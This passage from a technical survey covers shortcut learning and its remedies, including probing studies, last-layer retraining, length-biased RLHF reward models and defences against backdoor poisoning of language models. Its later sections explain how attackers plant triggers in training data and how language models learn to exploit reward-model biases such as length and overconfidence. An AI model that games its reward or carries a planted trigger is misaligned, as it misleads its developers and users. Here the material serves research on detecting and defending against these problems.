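A high K means the shortcut is a main cause of the difficulty. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Bell and colleagues advise users to calculate K for their own data and trust the benchmark with the closest value. Calculating K requires cue labels, and K covers only the shortcuts those labels describe.

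Plain training is also a stronger baseline than many papers suggest. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned it as carefully as 13 alternatives on seven image datasets and averaged five runs. Many of the debiasing methods did not reliably beat it. Randomly altering the training images, a general technique not designed to reduce bias, beat it more consistently. Most of these datasets concern differences between demographic groups, and Tan and colleagues note that gains were easier to achieve on Waterbirds.

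They also checked whether successes on the validation data held up on the test data. Deep feature reweighting improved accuracy for both groups on all seven validation sets, but on only two of the test sets. The method normally retrains on validation data, which may have inflated its validation results.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps combine the four recommendations of Shrestha and colleagues with the later evidence.

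1. **Hold three sets apart from the training data.** One validation set should have the training shortcut, and another should have a related shift or enough conflicting examples to measure each group. The final test set should stay unused until every setting is fixed. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error for a group is 28 points with two examples, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400. If a method trains on validation data, it needs a separate part for choosing settings, as in the paper on evidential alignment.

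2. **Fix the selection rule in advance.** With cue labels and ample data, worst-group accuracy is suitable, and with less data the average over groups is safer. Without cue labels, worst-class accuracy is the best-supported rule, provided the shortcut affects the classes unequally. Repeating the choice with in-distribution accuracy shows how much the result depends on knowing the shift.

3. **Give every method the same search.** *Change is Hard* allows each algorithm 16 random settings. Plain training should get as many, and Tan and colleagues recommend concentrating on the optimiser, its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights.

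4. **Repeat the chosen setting with new random seeds.** *Change is Hard* uses three seeds, and Tan and colleagues average five runs. The replications of ReBias show why this matters for plain training too, since its score at one correlation differed by more than 20 points between studies.

5. **Include simple competitors.** Besides plain training, these are random image changes, example weighting, retraining the last layer on balanced data, and the shortcut model alone. If the test reverses the training frequencies, as VQA-CP does, a guesser that reverses them belongs in the table as well.

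6. **Report accuracies separately.** The same trained model should have its in-distribution accuracy, average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy listed side by side. For each known cue, including those withheld from the method, the table should give accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples. With several cues, it should also give the worst combination.

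## Whether the shortcut remains inside the network

A method that adjusts logits could stop a network from using a cue without removing the cue from its features. Suppose the last layer computes the logit for "waterbird" as 3 × (water in the background) + 1 × (webbed feet). Changing the 3 to 0 makes the network ignore the background, but the feature that detects water is still there. A network that no longer detects water could have the same accuracy on test images, so accuracy can't show whether the feature remains.

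### Reading the cue from the features

To look for the cue, researchers freeze the network and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its features. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained linear probes on BERT's features for sentence pairs. They used separate probes to test whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, and whether it contains one of 27 negative words such as "nobody". Half the examples for each probe contained the cue, so guessing would score 50%.

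Accuracy does not show how easily a probe finds the cue, so they also measured minimum description length. This is the number of bits needed to send the probe's labels to someone who already has the features. They estimated it in three steps:

1. Send the first 2% of the labels at one bit each.
2. Train the probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 1 bit at p = 0.5.
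3. Repeat with larger batches until no labels are left.

Compression is the number of bits needed to encode the labels at one bit each, divided by the number needed with the probe. The 18,542 training labels for word overlap take about 5,800 bits at a compression of 3.2, and about 3,800 bits at 4.9. The more clearly the cue is represented in the features, the fewer examples the probe needs and the higher the compression.

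The table gives the results for word overlap on MNLI. The last column is accuracy on the HANS pairs that share all their words but are not entailments.

| Training | Shortcut model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Conflicting HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| Pretraining only | – | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Plain training | – | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT, frozen | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
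| Product of experts | overlap features, trained jointly | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT, trained jointly | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | overlap features, trained jointly | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | 4.1 | 92.2 | 57.1 |
| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT, frozen | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
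| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT, trained jointly | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

Plain training makes the cue much easier to read from the network than pretraining does. Every remedy makes it easier still, while also improving accuracy on HANS. The smallest increase, from 3.2 to 3.6, is close to the variation between runs, but the largest increases are well beyond it.

Mendelson and Belinkov also varied γ, the exponent in the debiased focal loss that controls how much the loss down-weights examples the shortcut model gets right. Compression for overlap and subsequence rose as γ increased from 1 to 4. Only γ changed, so differences between methods cannot explain this trend.

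Two exceptions on SNLI show that a model can become more robust without the cue becoming easier to read. Compression for word overlap was 4.6 after plain training, 4.2 after confidence regularisation and 4.1 after focal loss with a frozen TinyBERT. Accuracy on the conflicting HANS pairs rose from 48.4% to 62.0% with confidence regularisation and to 55.7% with focal loss.

Compression correlated positively with the gain in shifted accuracy in six of the seven combinations of cue and dataset, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negative words on MNLI, at −0.26. There, compression rose from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85, but accuracy on the hard test pairs stayed within about a point of the 76.7% reached with plain training, so there was hardly any gain to correlate with. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level on its own.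 The evidence that compression rises is stronger than the evidence that it rises with robustness.

### Why a corrected model might encode the cue

A probe can show that the features contain information about the shortcut, but not whether the last layer uses it. The main model may need to detect the cue to discount it. Confidence regularisation, for example, trains the main model to make less certain predictions on examples that the shortcut model solves, which it can only do if it recognises those examples. With a product of experts, an overconfident shortcut model makes the main model subtract part of the cue's contribution, which also requires detecting the cue.

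Focal loss can also reward the main model for encoding the cue. As the earlier three-class example showed, γ = 2 can turn the cue into evidence against its usual class, and a higher γ makes that evidence stronger. This would explain the trend with γ, but it is inferred from the loss, and the study did not test it. The HANS scores cannot show whether it happened, because a model that treated word overlap as evidence against entailment would also do well on the conflicting pairs.

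Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that these methods make predictions less biased but are a poor way to obtain unbiased features. They add that making a cue more readable is not necessarily bad, since some cues, such as negation, matter to a sentence's meaning. They also tested whether the methods make all linguistic information easier to read, using nine properties such as tense and the number of the subject. Average compression was slightly higher than after plain training for all nine, but most of the increases were about the size of the variation between runs. The increase for the cues was much larger.

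### From one cue to another

*When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) studied predictions instead of features, because a probe does not show what a model relies on. It used six two-class tasks built for the study, three with sequences of numbers and three with sentences. Each task had a known cue, such as an inserted number that correlated with one class, and a hidden cue, such as a number that appeared in both sequences. The shortcut model received only the known cue.

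They measured how often BERT's prediction agreed with each cue. Agreement of 50% means the cue has no influence. Each cell gives the result for plain training, then for the product of experts.

| Task | Agreement with known cue | Agreement with hidden cue | Accuracy without either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers | 98.6 / 50.2 | 53.4 / 60.3 | 94.5 / 94.0 |
| Compare sums of five numbers | 97.8 / 49.9 | 60.6 / 62.7 | 83.0 / 80.8 |
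| Test sums for divisibility by 7, 11 or 13 | 97.9 / 50.2 | 68.7 / 99.2 | 49.9 / 50.0 |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 90.2 / 49.5 | 75.0 / 100.0 | 67.6 / 70.1 |
| Evaluate "and" and "or" | 84.7 / 49.5 | 63.7 / 74.6 | 100.0 / 93.8 |
| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 92.4 / 47.7 | 72.7 / 100.0 | 50.2 / 50.6 |

The product removed the influence of the known cue but increased reliance on the hidden one in every task. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, which BERT could not learn, the model relied almost entirely on the hidden cue. Example weighting also increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks, while confidence regularisation reduced it in three. Shrestha and colleagues saw a similar shift when they labelled only some of the seven cues in their digit images.

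When Ravichander and colleagues left out the hidden cue, the product still scored only 50.2% on divisibility and 52.8% on pronouns. Removing a shortcut did not make the network learn a task that was too hard for it. DeBERTa-large, a larger model, gave similar results. These datasets are artificial and contain at most two cues, so they show that such a switch can happen but not how often it happens in real data.

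### Probing models trained with a feature penalty

In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the same probes to DCT, their contrastive method. DCT pulls together examples with the same label whose cues are least alike, choosing partners from the training examples that the shortcut model confidently gets wrong. It also pushes apart examples with different labels that the shortcut model represents most similarly. All the remedies they compared used the same TinyBERT shortcut model.

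| Method (trained on MNLI) | Compression, overlap | Probe accuracy, overlap | Compression, negative words | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 3.29 | 88.8 | 2.44 | 61.2 |
| Example weighting | 3.68 | 90.4 | 2.53 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 92.4 | 2.47 | 67.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 93.3 | 2.70 | 64.9 |
| DCT | 2.79 | 85.4 | 1.88 | 68.3 |

DCT is the only remedy here that made the cues harder for the probe to detect than plain training did, and it did so on SNLI and FEVER too. It did not remove them, though, since the probe still detected word overlap with 85% accuracy, well above the 77% that Mendelson and Belinkov measured before any fine-tuning. DCT scored only one point higher than the product on HANS, so weaker encoding of the cue brought little extra robustness.

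These results also cast doubt on one of the exceptions on SNLI, since confidence regularisation raised compression for word overlap on that dataset from 4.39 to 5.20 in this study. The two studies used different shortcut models, which may explain the disagreement.

Adversarial training also leaves much of the cue in the features, as Belinkov and colleagues found when they trained a new classifier on their frozen encoder. Even with a random-weight encoder, a classifier reached 63% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. They suggest that the cue passed through the pretrained word embeddings, which adversarial training did not change. Probe scores therefore need a baseline from an untrained network or one that has only been pretrained.

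Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had similar results with attributes such as an author's race. Their adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, but a separately trained classifier predicted the attributes substantially better than that, though less well than without adversarial training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also recovered considerable information about the attributes after adversarial training, though usually less as the adversary's strength increased. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses how adversarial removal can fail even with linear models, in a case where the cue agrees with the label on all the examples nearest the boundary of a classifier that uses only the real signal.

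None of these studies probed a model trained with ReBias, so it is unknown how much information about colour its features carry. As explained earlier, they cannot be fully independent of colour. Even a probe that found nothing would not prove that the information had been removed. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a linear probe's score also depends on the number of examples, the share of inputs that contain evidence of the cue, and the geometry of the features.

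### Retraining only the last layer

If ordinary training already produces useful features, changing how the last layer combines them may be enough to keep a classifier from relying on a shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network in the ordinary way, keep the earlier layers fixed, and fit a new last layer on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and cue is equally common.

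After plain training on Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background, a network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on full pictures and 93.7% on pictures with the background replaced by plain grey. When the training data contained no conflicting examples, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

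Another experiment used coloured digits, grouped into five classes of two digits each. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which was 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation.

| Correlation between colour and class | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.1 | 66.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New last layer | 93.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

A network that scores zero after plain training may therefore still have information about shape. This qualifies the earlier account of gradient starvation, since the features can be good enough for a new last layer.

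Some of these features come from pretraining rather than from training on the biased data. On Waterbirds, a new last layer scored 88.7% on a network that had only been pretrained on ImageNet, and 92.9% when that network had also been fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Without pretraining, the score was 53.9%. Pretraining mattered less on CelebA, which has far more images. The score there was 88.3% with pretraining and 85.0% without it.

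The features can also be missing from the network. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck and used the vehicle as the label. When the digit always matched the vehicle, a new last layer identified the vehicle about as poorly as one added to a network trained only on the digits, which scored 61.4%.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes the method's success mainly to better group balance in the held-out data, and finds limited gains when that data is as unbalanced as the training set.

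### Logits that roughly add

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the network's logits for a full Waterbirds picture, the bird on a plain background, and the background alone. The logit for the full picture was close to the sum of the other two, a pattern they call logit additivity. For example, if the bird contributes 3 to the "landbird" logit and the water contributes −4, the logit for the full picture is about −1.

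Corrections to the logits also treat the cue's evidence as a separate term, so this is a reason to expect them to work on such data. However, the finding comes only from Waterbirds, whose makers pasted birds onto unrelated backgrounds. When the input is a pair of sentences, word overlap is harder to separate from meaning, so additivity may not hold.

### Whether the last layer could use the cue again

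In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) test whether a cue that remains in the features can still affect predictions. Within each class, they find the direction in feature space that separates the two values of the cue. They then triple each test example's component along that direction and apply the original last layer. If errors that follow the cue become more common, the last layer is still sensitive to it.

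One audit covered GroupDRO, deep feature reweighting, Just Train Twice and four methods that train the network to make the cue unreadable within each class. On Waterbirds, a linear probe within each class detected the background with 85.0% accuracy after plain training and 84.6% on average after these remedies, so even the methods that targeted the features had hardly removed information about the background.

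The last layers differed more. On SpuCoDogs, where small dogs are usually indoors and big dogs outdoors, amplifying this cue lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points for a network trained on balanced data, 10.8 for GroupDRO, and 21.0 to 45.8 for the four feature methods. Amplifying random directions had almost no effect. On CelebA, GroupDRO and deep feature reweighting also lost about 24 points.

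Before amplifying the cue direction, Lu and Ji remove part of its overlap with the direction that separates the labels, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how much they remove. On CelebA, the average loss was 38.7 points when they removed none of the overlap and 1.9 points when they removed all of it. The four feature methods are also weak examples of their kind, with worst-group accuracies of only 21% to 39% on Waterbirds before the test.

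### Removing part of a fine-tuning update

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) look for the shortcut in a language model's weights. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and apply singular value decomposition to the difference. This splits the difference into pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size (its singular value). They then add only the largest pieces to the original weights, with no further training.

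They tested three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments (online comments labelled for toxicity), MNLI, FEVER and a set of question pairs. Keeping 5% to 20% of the pieces narrowed the accuracy gap between the common and rare groups by 23% to 68% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract mentions a reduction of up to five times, but a 68% reduction is about threefold. On CivilComments, keeping random pieces or only the smallest ones gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap.

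One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning stores the task mainly in the larger pieces of the update and the shortcut mainly in the smaller ones. Another is that discarding pieces partly undoes the fine-tuning. This clearly happened in a control experiment where every negative film review in the training data began with the same marker. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on balanced test data, and discarding most of the update raised its score to 87%, almost matching the original model's 88%.

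Sun and Troitskii say the method needs no group labels, but they chose how much to keep in each case by measuring the gap between groups, which requires those labels. They also did not probe the kept and discarded pieces separately, so their results show less reliance on the shortcut but not where the network encodes it.

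## Use in reward models and against poisoned training data

Shortcuts also cause trouble when developers train language models on human preferences and when attackers plant a cue in the training data. Researchers have adapted both logit ensembling and representation penalties to these problems.

### How length becomes a shortcut

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one. If r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l the score of the other, the loss is

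−log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ is the sigmoid function.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model is trained to write responses that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the language model learns to exploit it.

Length is a common shortcut because people often prefer the longer response. In the test data of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the longer response was preferred in 58% of pairs. On these aligned examples, a plainly trained reward model based on the language model Gemma2-9B chose correctly 80.9% of the time. On the conflicting examples, where people preferred the shorter response, it was right only 47.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

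### A product of experts for scores

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trains two reward models together. The main expert is a language model with 7 billion parameters that can already follow instructions. The bias expert has only 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, both meant to make it learn simple patterns. Both experts receive the same prompt and response, but the method adds random noise to the bias expert's word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word. The noise should obscure the meaning while leaving the length visible. After training, the researchers discard the bias expert and use only the main expert to train the language model.

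The product of experts was designed for class probabilities, but a reward model gives only one score per response. A pair of responses solves this, because choosing between them is a classification problem with two classes, and the two scores serve as logits. Let r₁ and r₂ be the main expert's scores and s₁ and s₂ the bias expert's. Multiplying the two experts' probabilities and rescaling gives

P(first response is better) = σ((r₁ − r₂) + (s₁ − s₂)).

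The product therefore amounts to adding the experts' scores. Class frequencies complicated the earlier derivation but not this one, because the order of the responses in a pair is arbitrary.

Suppose the bias expert scores the longer response 2 points higher and the main expert has learned nothing yet. The combined model gives the longer response a probability of 0.88. Training then pushes the main expert's score difference towards the response people preferred, with a strength of 0.12 if that was the longer one and 0.88 if it was the shorter one. Under plain training, the strength would be 0.5 in either case.

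The paper's formula is less clear. It applies softmax to the sum of the logarithms of the two experts' scores, then puts the result into the pairwise loss. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the softmax would have to cover both responses in a pair. The two results would then differ by at most 1, so the loss could never fall below 0.31. The experiments may have combined the scores differently.

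Shen and colleagues tested the method on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reinforcement learning with a plain reward model made an Alpaca-based language model's responses 34% longer on average, while the main expert made them 14% longer. The difference was much smaller for two other language models, whose responses grew by only 2% and 7% even with the plain reward model. Human judges compared a limited number of samples from the two Alpaca-based models, and the one trained with the main expert won 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

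The correlation between length and score fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ and from 0.26 to 0.24 for one based on LLaMA.

The bias expert probably learned more than length. When Shen and colleagues varied the size of the models, the bias expert's accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main expert's. At 7.1 billion parameters, the bias expert scored 66.7% and the main expert 67.5%. By the check described earlier, a shortcut model this accurate has probably learned much of the task, so the precision condition fails.

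An outside test gave mixed results. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. The researchers showed that rewriting a step in more words, without changing its meaning, raised its score. They then used several reward models to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of problems, then average solution length.

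| Model that wrote the solutions | Plain reward model | Product of experts | CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 57.9 / 440 | 59.2 / 369 | 61.5 / 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2 / 445 | 46.3 / 391 | 49.3 / 308 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8 / 350 | 43.9 / 320 | 45.9 / 276 |

The product of experts selected shorter solutions every time, but accuracy rose for only one of the three models. CoLD also trains a noisy bias estimator, but it rewards the estimator's output for correlating with length and penalises the reward model's output for doing so. It then subtracts part of the estimated bias and a fixed penalty per token (a word or part of a word). The comparison favours CoLD because Zheng and colleagues designed it for this task, whereas the product of experts was designed to score whole responses.

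### Fitting the effect of length

Zhao and colleagues penalise the reward model's output instead of its internal features. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way, so that it acquires the length bias.
2. Train a small network that receives only the response's length and predicts the reward model's score. Its loss is −|ρ|, where ρ is the correlation between its predictions and the real scores.
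3. Continue training the reward model with the pairwise loss plus |ρ|, which penalises scores that correlate with the small network's predictions. The two networks take turns, switching every eight steps.

The small network is useful because length does not affect scores linearly. In their data, scores rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. Correlation can miss such a relationship. If responses of 50, 100 and 150 tokens get scores of 0, 1 and 0, a penalty on the correlation between length and score would be zero. A network that has learned the curve predicts the scores perfectly, so a penalty based on its predictions would be at its maximum of 1.

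Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with two methods that assume a linear relationship between length and reward. One subtracts a fixed amount per token, and the other, ODIN, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. The table shows the results for Gemma2-9B. To measure the win rate, a language model generates eight responses, and GPT-4 compares the one with the highest reward score to the language model's ordinary output. A correction removes GPT-4's bias towards longer responses.

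| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Average of the two | Win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.9 | 47.6 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 179 |
| Length penalty | 79.4 | 51.8 | 65.6 | 62.7 | 158 |
| ODIN | 76.8 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 168 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 123 |

FiMi-RM's accuracy fell by almost 12 points on the aligned pairs and rose by almost 19 on the conflicting ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average of the two accuracies improved by less than a point, because the loss on aligned pairs offset most of the gain on conflicting ones. The win rate still rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. It also rose for both models, by 3.6 and 2.1 points, when the reward models were used to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for training a language model.

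The penalty cannot distinguish padding from useful detail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer and that some prompts ask for one, so a correlation of zero may not be the right target.

### Separating features with a guarantee

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARD, a method that works on features. CARD needs a cue label for each training text, such as its length or whether it contains a certain phrase. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each text into a few numbers, called latent variables, and to reconstruct the text from them. The latent variables form two groups, and only one may depend on the cue. A penalty based on HSIC, the measure of dependence that ReBias uses, discourages the other group from carrying information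 about the cue. A small reward model is then trained on that other group alone.

The guarantee is a theorem about data produced by an invertible function of hidden variables, some of which depend on the cue. The cue must affect those variables strongly enough that the probability of any event involving them differs between at least two values of the cue. A model that exactly matches the data distribution then recovers all the information in the variables that don't depend on the cue, and nothing else. Real training only approximates this. On artificial data that met the assumptions, the true and learned variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

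A second theorem doesn't require cue labels, but it does require several people to rate the responses. It classes whatever influences all the raters as genuine and everything else as spurious, so if every rater favours long answers, length counts as genuine.

The text experiments tested cues other than length. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually marked the correct answer in training but not in the test. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across tests with different strengths of correlation.

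| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 31% |
| CRM, an earlier invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD is the only method clearly above chance in both columns, but 60% is still low for deciding whether a review is positive. Separating the features added only 5 of the 29 points gained. The other 24 came from replacing the plain model's features with the autoencoder's, since a reward model trained on both groups of latent variables scored 55% on the reviews. Separation had a clearer effect on reliance on the concepts, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15 when measured directly.

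### When one bias replaces another

Removing a reward model's preference for length can lead the language model to exploit something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

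| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so testing only that would have missed the damage. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers, since shorter responses may also leave less room for reasoning. It also covers only one small language model, one reward model and a simple penalty, so the size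 of the effect may differ for a product of experts or for FiMi-RM.

Ravichander and colleagues found the same pattern in classifiers, where removing a known cue increased reliance on a hidden one. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder to detect because the language model's responses change during training. Researchers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a successful repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, they keep the reward model and test set fixed and vary only the initial language model.

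They also retested a published correction that estimates the effect of length from responses with similar lengths and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled the responses to all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whichever direction that took. With one of the models, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

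Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works and found that none reports enough to rule out substitution. Twelve report better results from the language model after the repair, but do not measure what happened to its other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two different language models against the repaired reward model, or using it to choose among their responses. They then recommend measuring the responses' length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), as well as correctness. These tests can detect a substitution only if it affects one of the measured properties.

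### Triggers as planted shortcuts

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a particular phrase, to a small part of the training data and usually changes the labels of those examples to a target class. A model trained on this data learns the trigger as a shortcut, so it predicts the target class when the trigger appears and works normally otherwise.

Logit ensembling weakens the training signal from aligned examples. In one respect, this makes it better suited to defending against backdoors than to preventing ordinary shortcuts, because the aligned examples in a backdoor attack mostly have false labels and the defender wants the main model to ignore them.

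*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a defence called denoised product of experts (DPoE). Its shortcut model, called the trigger-only model, consists of the first few layers of the main network. The two models train together as a product of experts, with a fixed weight β on the trigger-only model's log-probabilities. When the trigger-only model confidently predicts the false label of a poisoned example, the main model has little left to learn from that example.

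Some false labels still affect the main model, so DPoE adds a standard technique for noisy labels. One option, R-Drop, runs each example through the network twice, with different parts switched off each time, and penalises differences between the two predictions. Another, label smoothing, replaces each label with a slightly less certain one.

The defender also has to choose β and the other settings without clean data or any knowledge of the trigger. DPoE treats a training example as suspect if the trigger-only model gives its label a probability close to 1 and the main model gives it a low probability, and as clean in the opposite case. A good setting gives the main model low accuracy on the suspect examples and high accuracy on the clean ones. This relies on the trigger-only model having found the trigger, since otherwise the suspect set may contain few poisoned examples.

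Liu and colleagues tested DPoE with BERT on film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts (OffensEval) and news topics (AG News). In the hardest test, they poisoned 20% of the training data with a mixture of inserted words, an inserted sentence and an unusual sentence structure. Each cell gives the attack success rate (the share of test examples with a trigger that the model assigns to the target class), then accuracy on clean test data.

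| Training | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, poisoned data | 96.8 / 89.6 | 98.9 / 81.0 | 99.9 / 94.1 |
| Earlier defence with the lowest attack success | 49.6 / 85.3 | 32.9 / 75.4 | 42.9 / 88.3 |
| Product of experts alone | 28.4 / 89.7 | 6.4 / 81.5 | 9.7 / 89.8 |
| DPoE with R-Drop | 12.7 / 89.7 | 5.9 / 83.7 | 10.1 / 90.8 |
| DPoE with label smoothing | 19.0 / 90.8 | 10.6 / 84.1 | 4.9 / 93.2 |
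| Plain, clean data | 20.6 / 91.2 | 4.9 / 83.5 | 2.1 / 94.5 |

The last row is above zero because even a model without a backdoor sometimes misclassifies an altered text as the target class. The product alone provides most of the protection. The noise techniques mainly restore accuracy on clean data, and none of the four Liu and colleagues tried was best in every case. With the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, DPoE with R-Drop reduced attack success on the mixed triggers from 93.6% to 6.3% on OffensEval and from 91.9% to 16.3% on SST-2.

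A defender often does not know whether the data is poisoned, so a defence should do no harm when there is no trigger. The product alone changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points on all three tasks when the training data was clean.

### A removable decoy branch

The models in these tests had already learned from clean text before fine-tuning. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, argue that starting from such models makes the defence easier, because poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the features. They found poisoned and clean examples mixed together in the features of image networks trained from scratch.

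The Trapping and Removing method adds a small decoy branch that runs from the image straight to the final classifier, parallel to the main network. In early training, the decoy learned the trigger faster than the main network, while the main network learned more of the real task. After training, the defender deletes the decoy.

The method averages the two branches' probabilities instead of multiplying them, and gives more weight to the less certain branch. This lets the main network learn from clean images that the decoy already classifies well, but it can also lead the main network to learn the trigger. Suppose there are ten classes, and on a poisoned image the decoy gives the target class 0.99 while the main network gives every class 0.1. The main network gets about 97% of the weight, so the combined probability is only 0.13 and the loss is 2.0. The main network could lower this loss by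 learning the trigger. A product of experts would give a combined probability of 0.99 and a loss of 0.01.

Training therefore needs additional losses to keep the two branches different. One penalises similarity between their features, and another rewards differences between their predictions. Two more use each branch's average features from the previous pass through the data. They keep the decoy's features close to its own earlier average and push each branch's features away from the other's.

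Zhu and colleagues removed these losses in turn on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over five attacks.

| Losses used | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None of the four | 90.8% |
| All except the one on predictions | 89.1% |
| All except the one on features | 44.3% |
| Only the ones on features and predictions | 36.3% |
| All four | 0.5% |

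Separating only the features hardly helped. The researchers attribute this to the branches' shared final classifier, which can still learn to assign the target class to two different sets of features. Separating only the predictions stopped simple triggers but not the more complex ones.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the training data poisoned, accuracy on clean images averaged 89.4% with the defence and 89.8% with no defence. Four of the attacks leave the labels correct and only add the trigger to images of the target class. On unpoisoned training data, the method lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 90.4%. The experiments compare it with ten other defences but not with DPoE, so they do not test whether DPoE would fail on networks trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can change only the data. They expect that triggers optimised during training, with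 more complex patterns, may be harder for a small decoy to capture.
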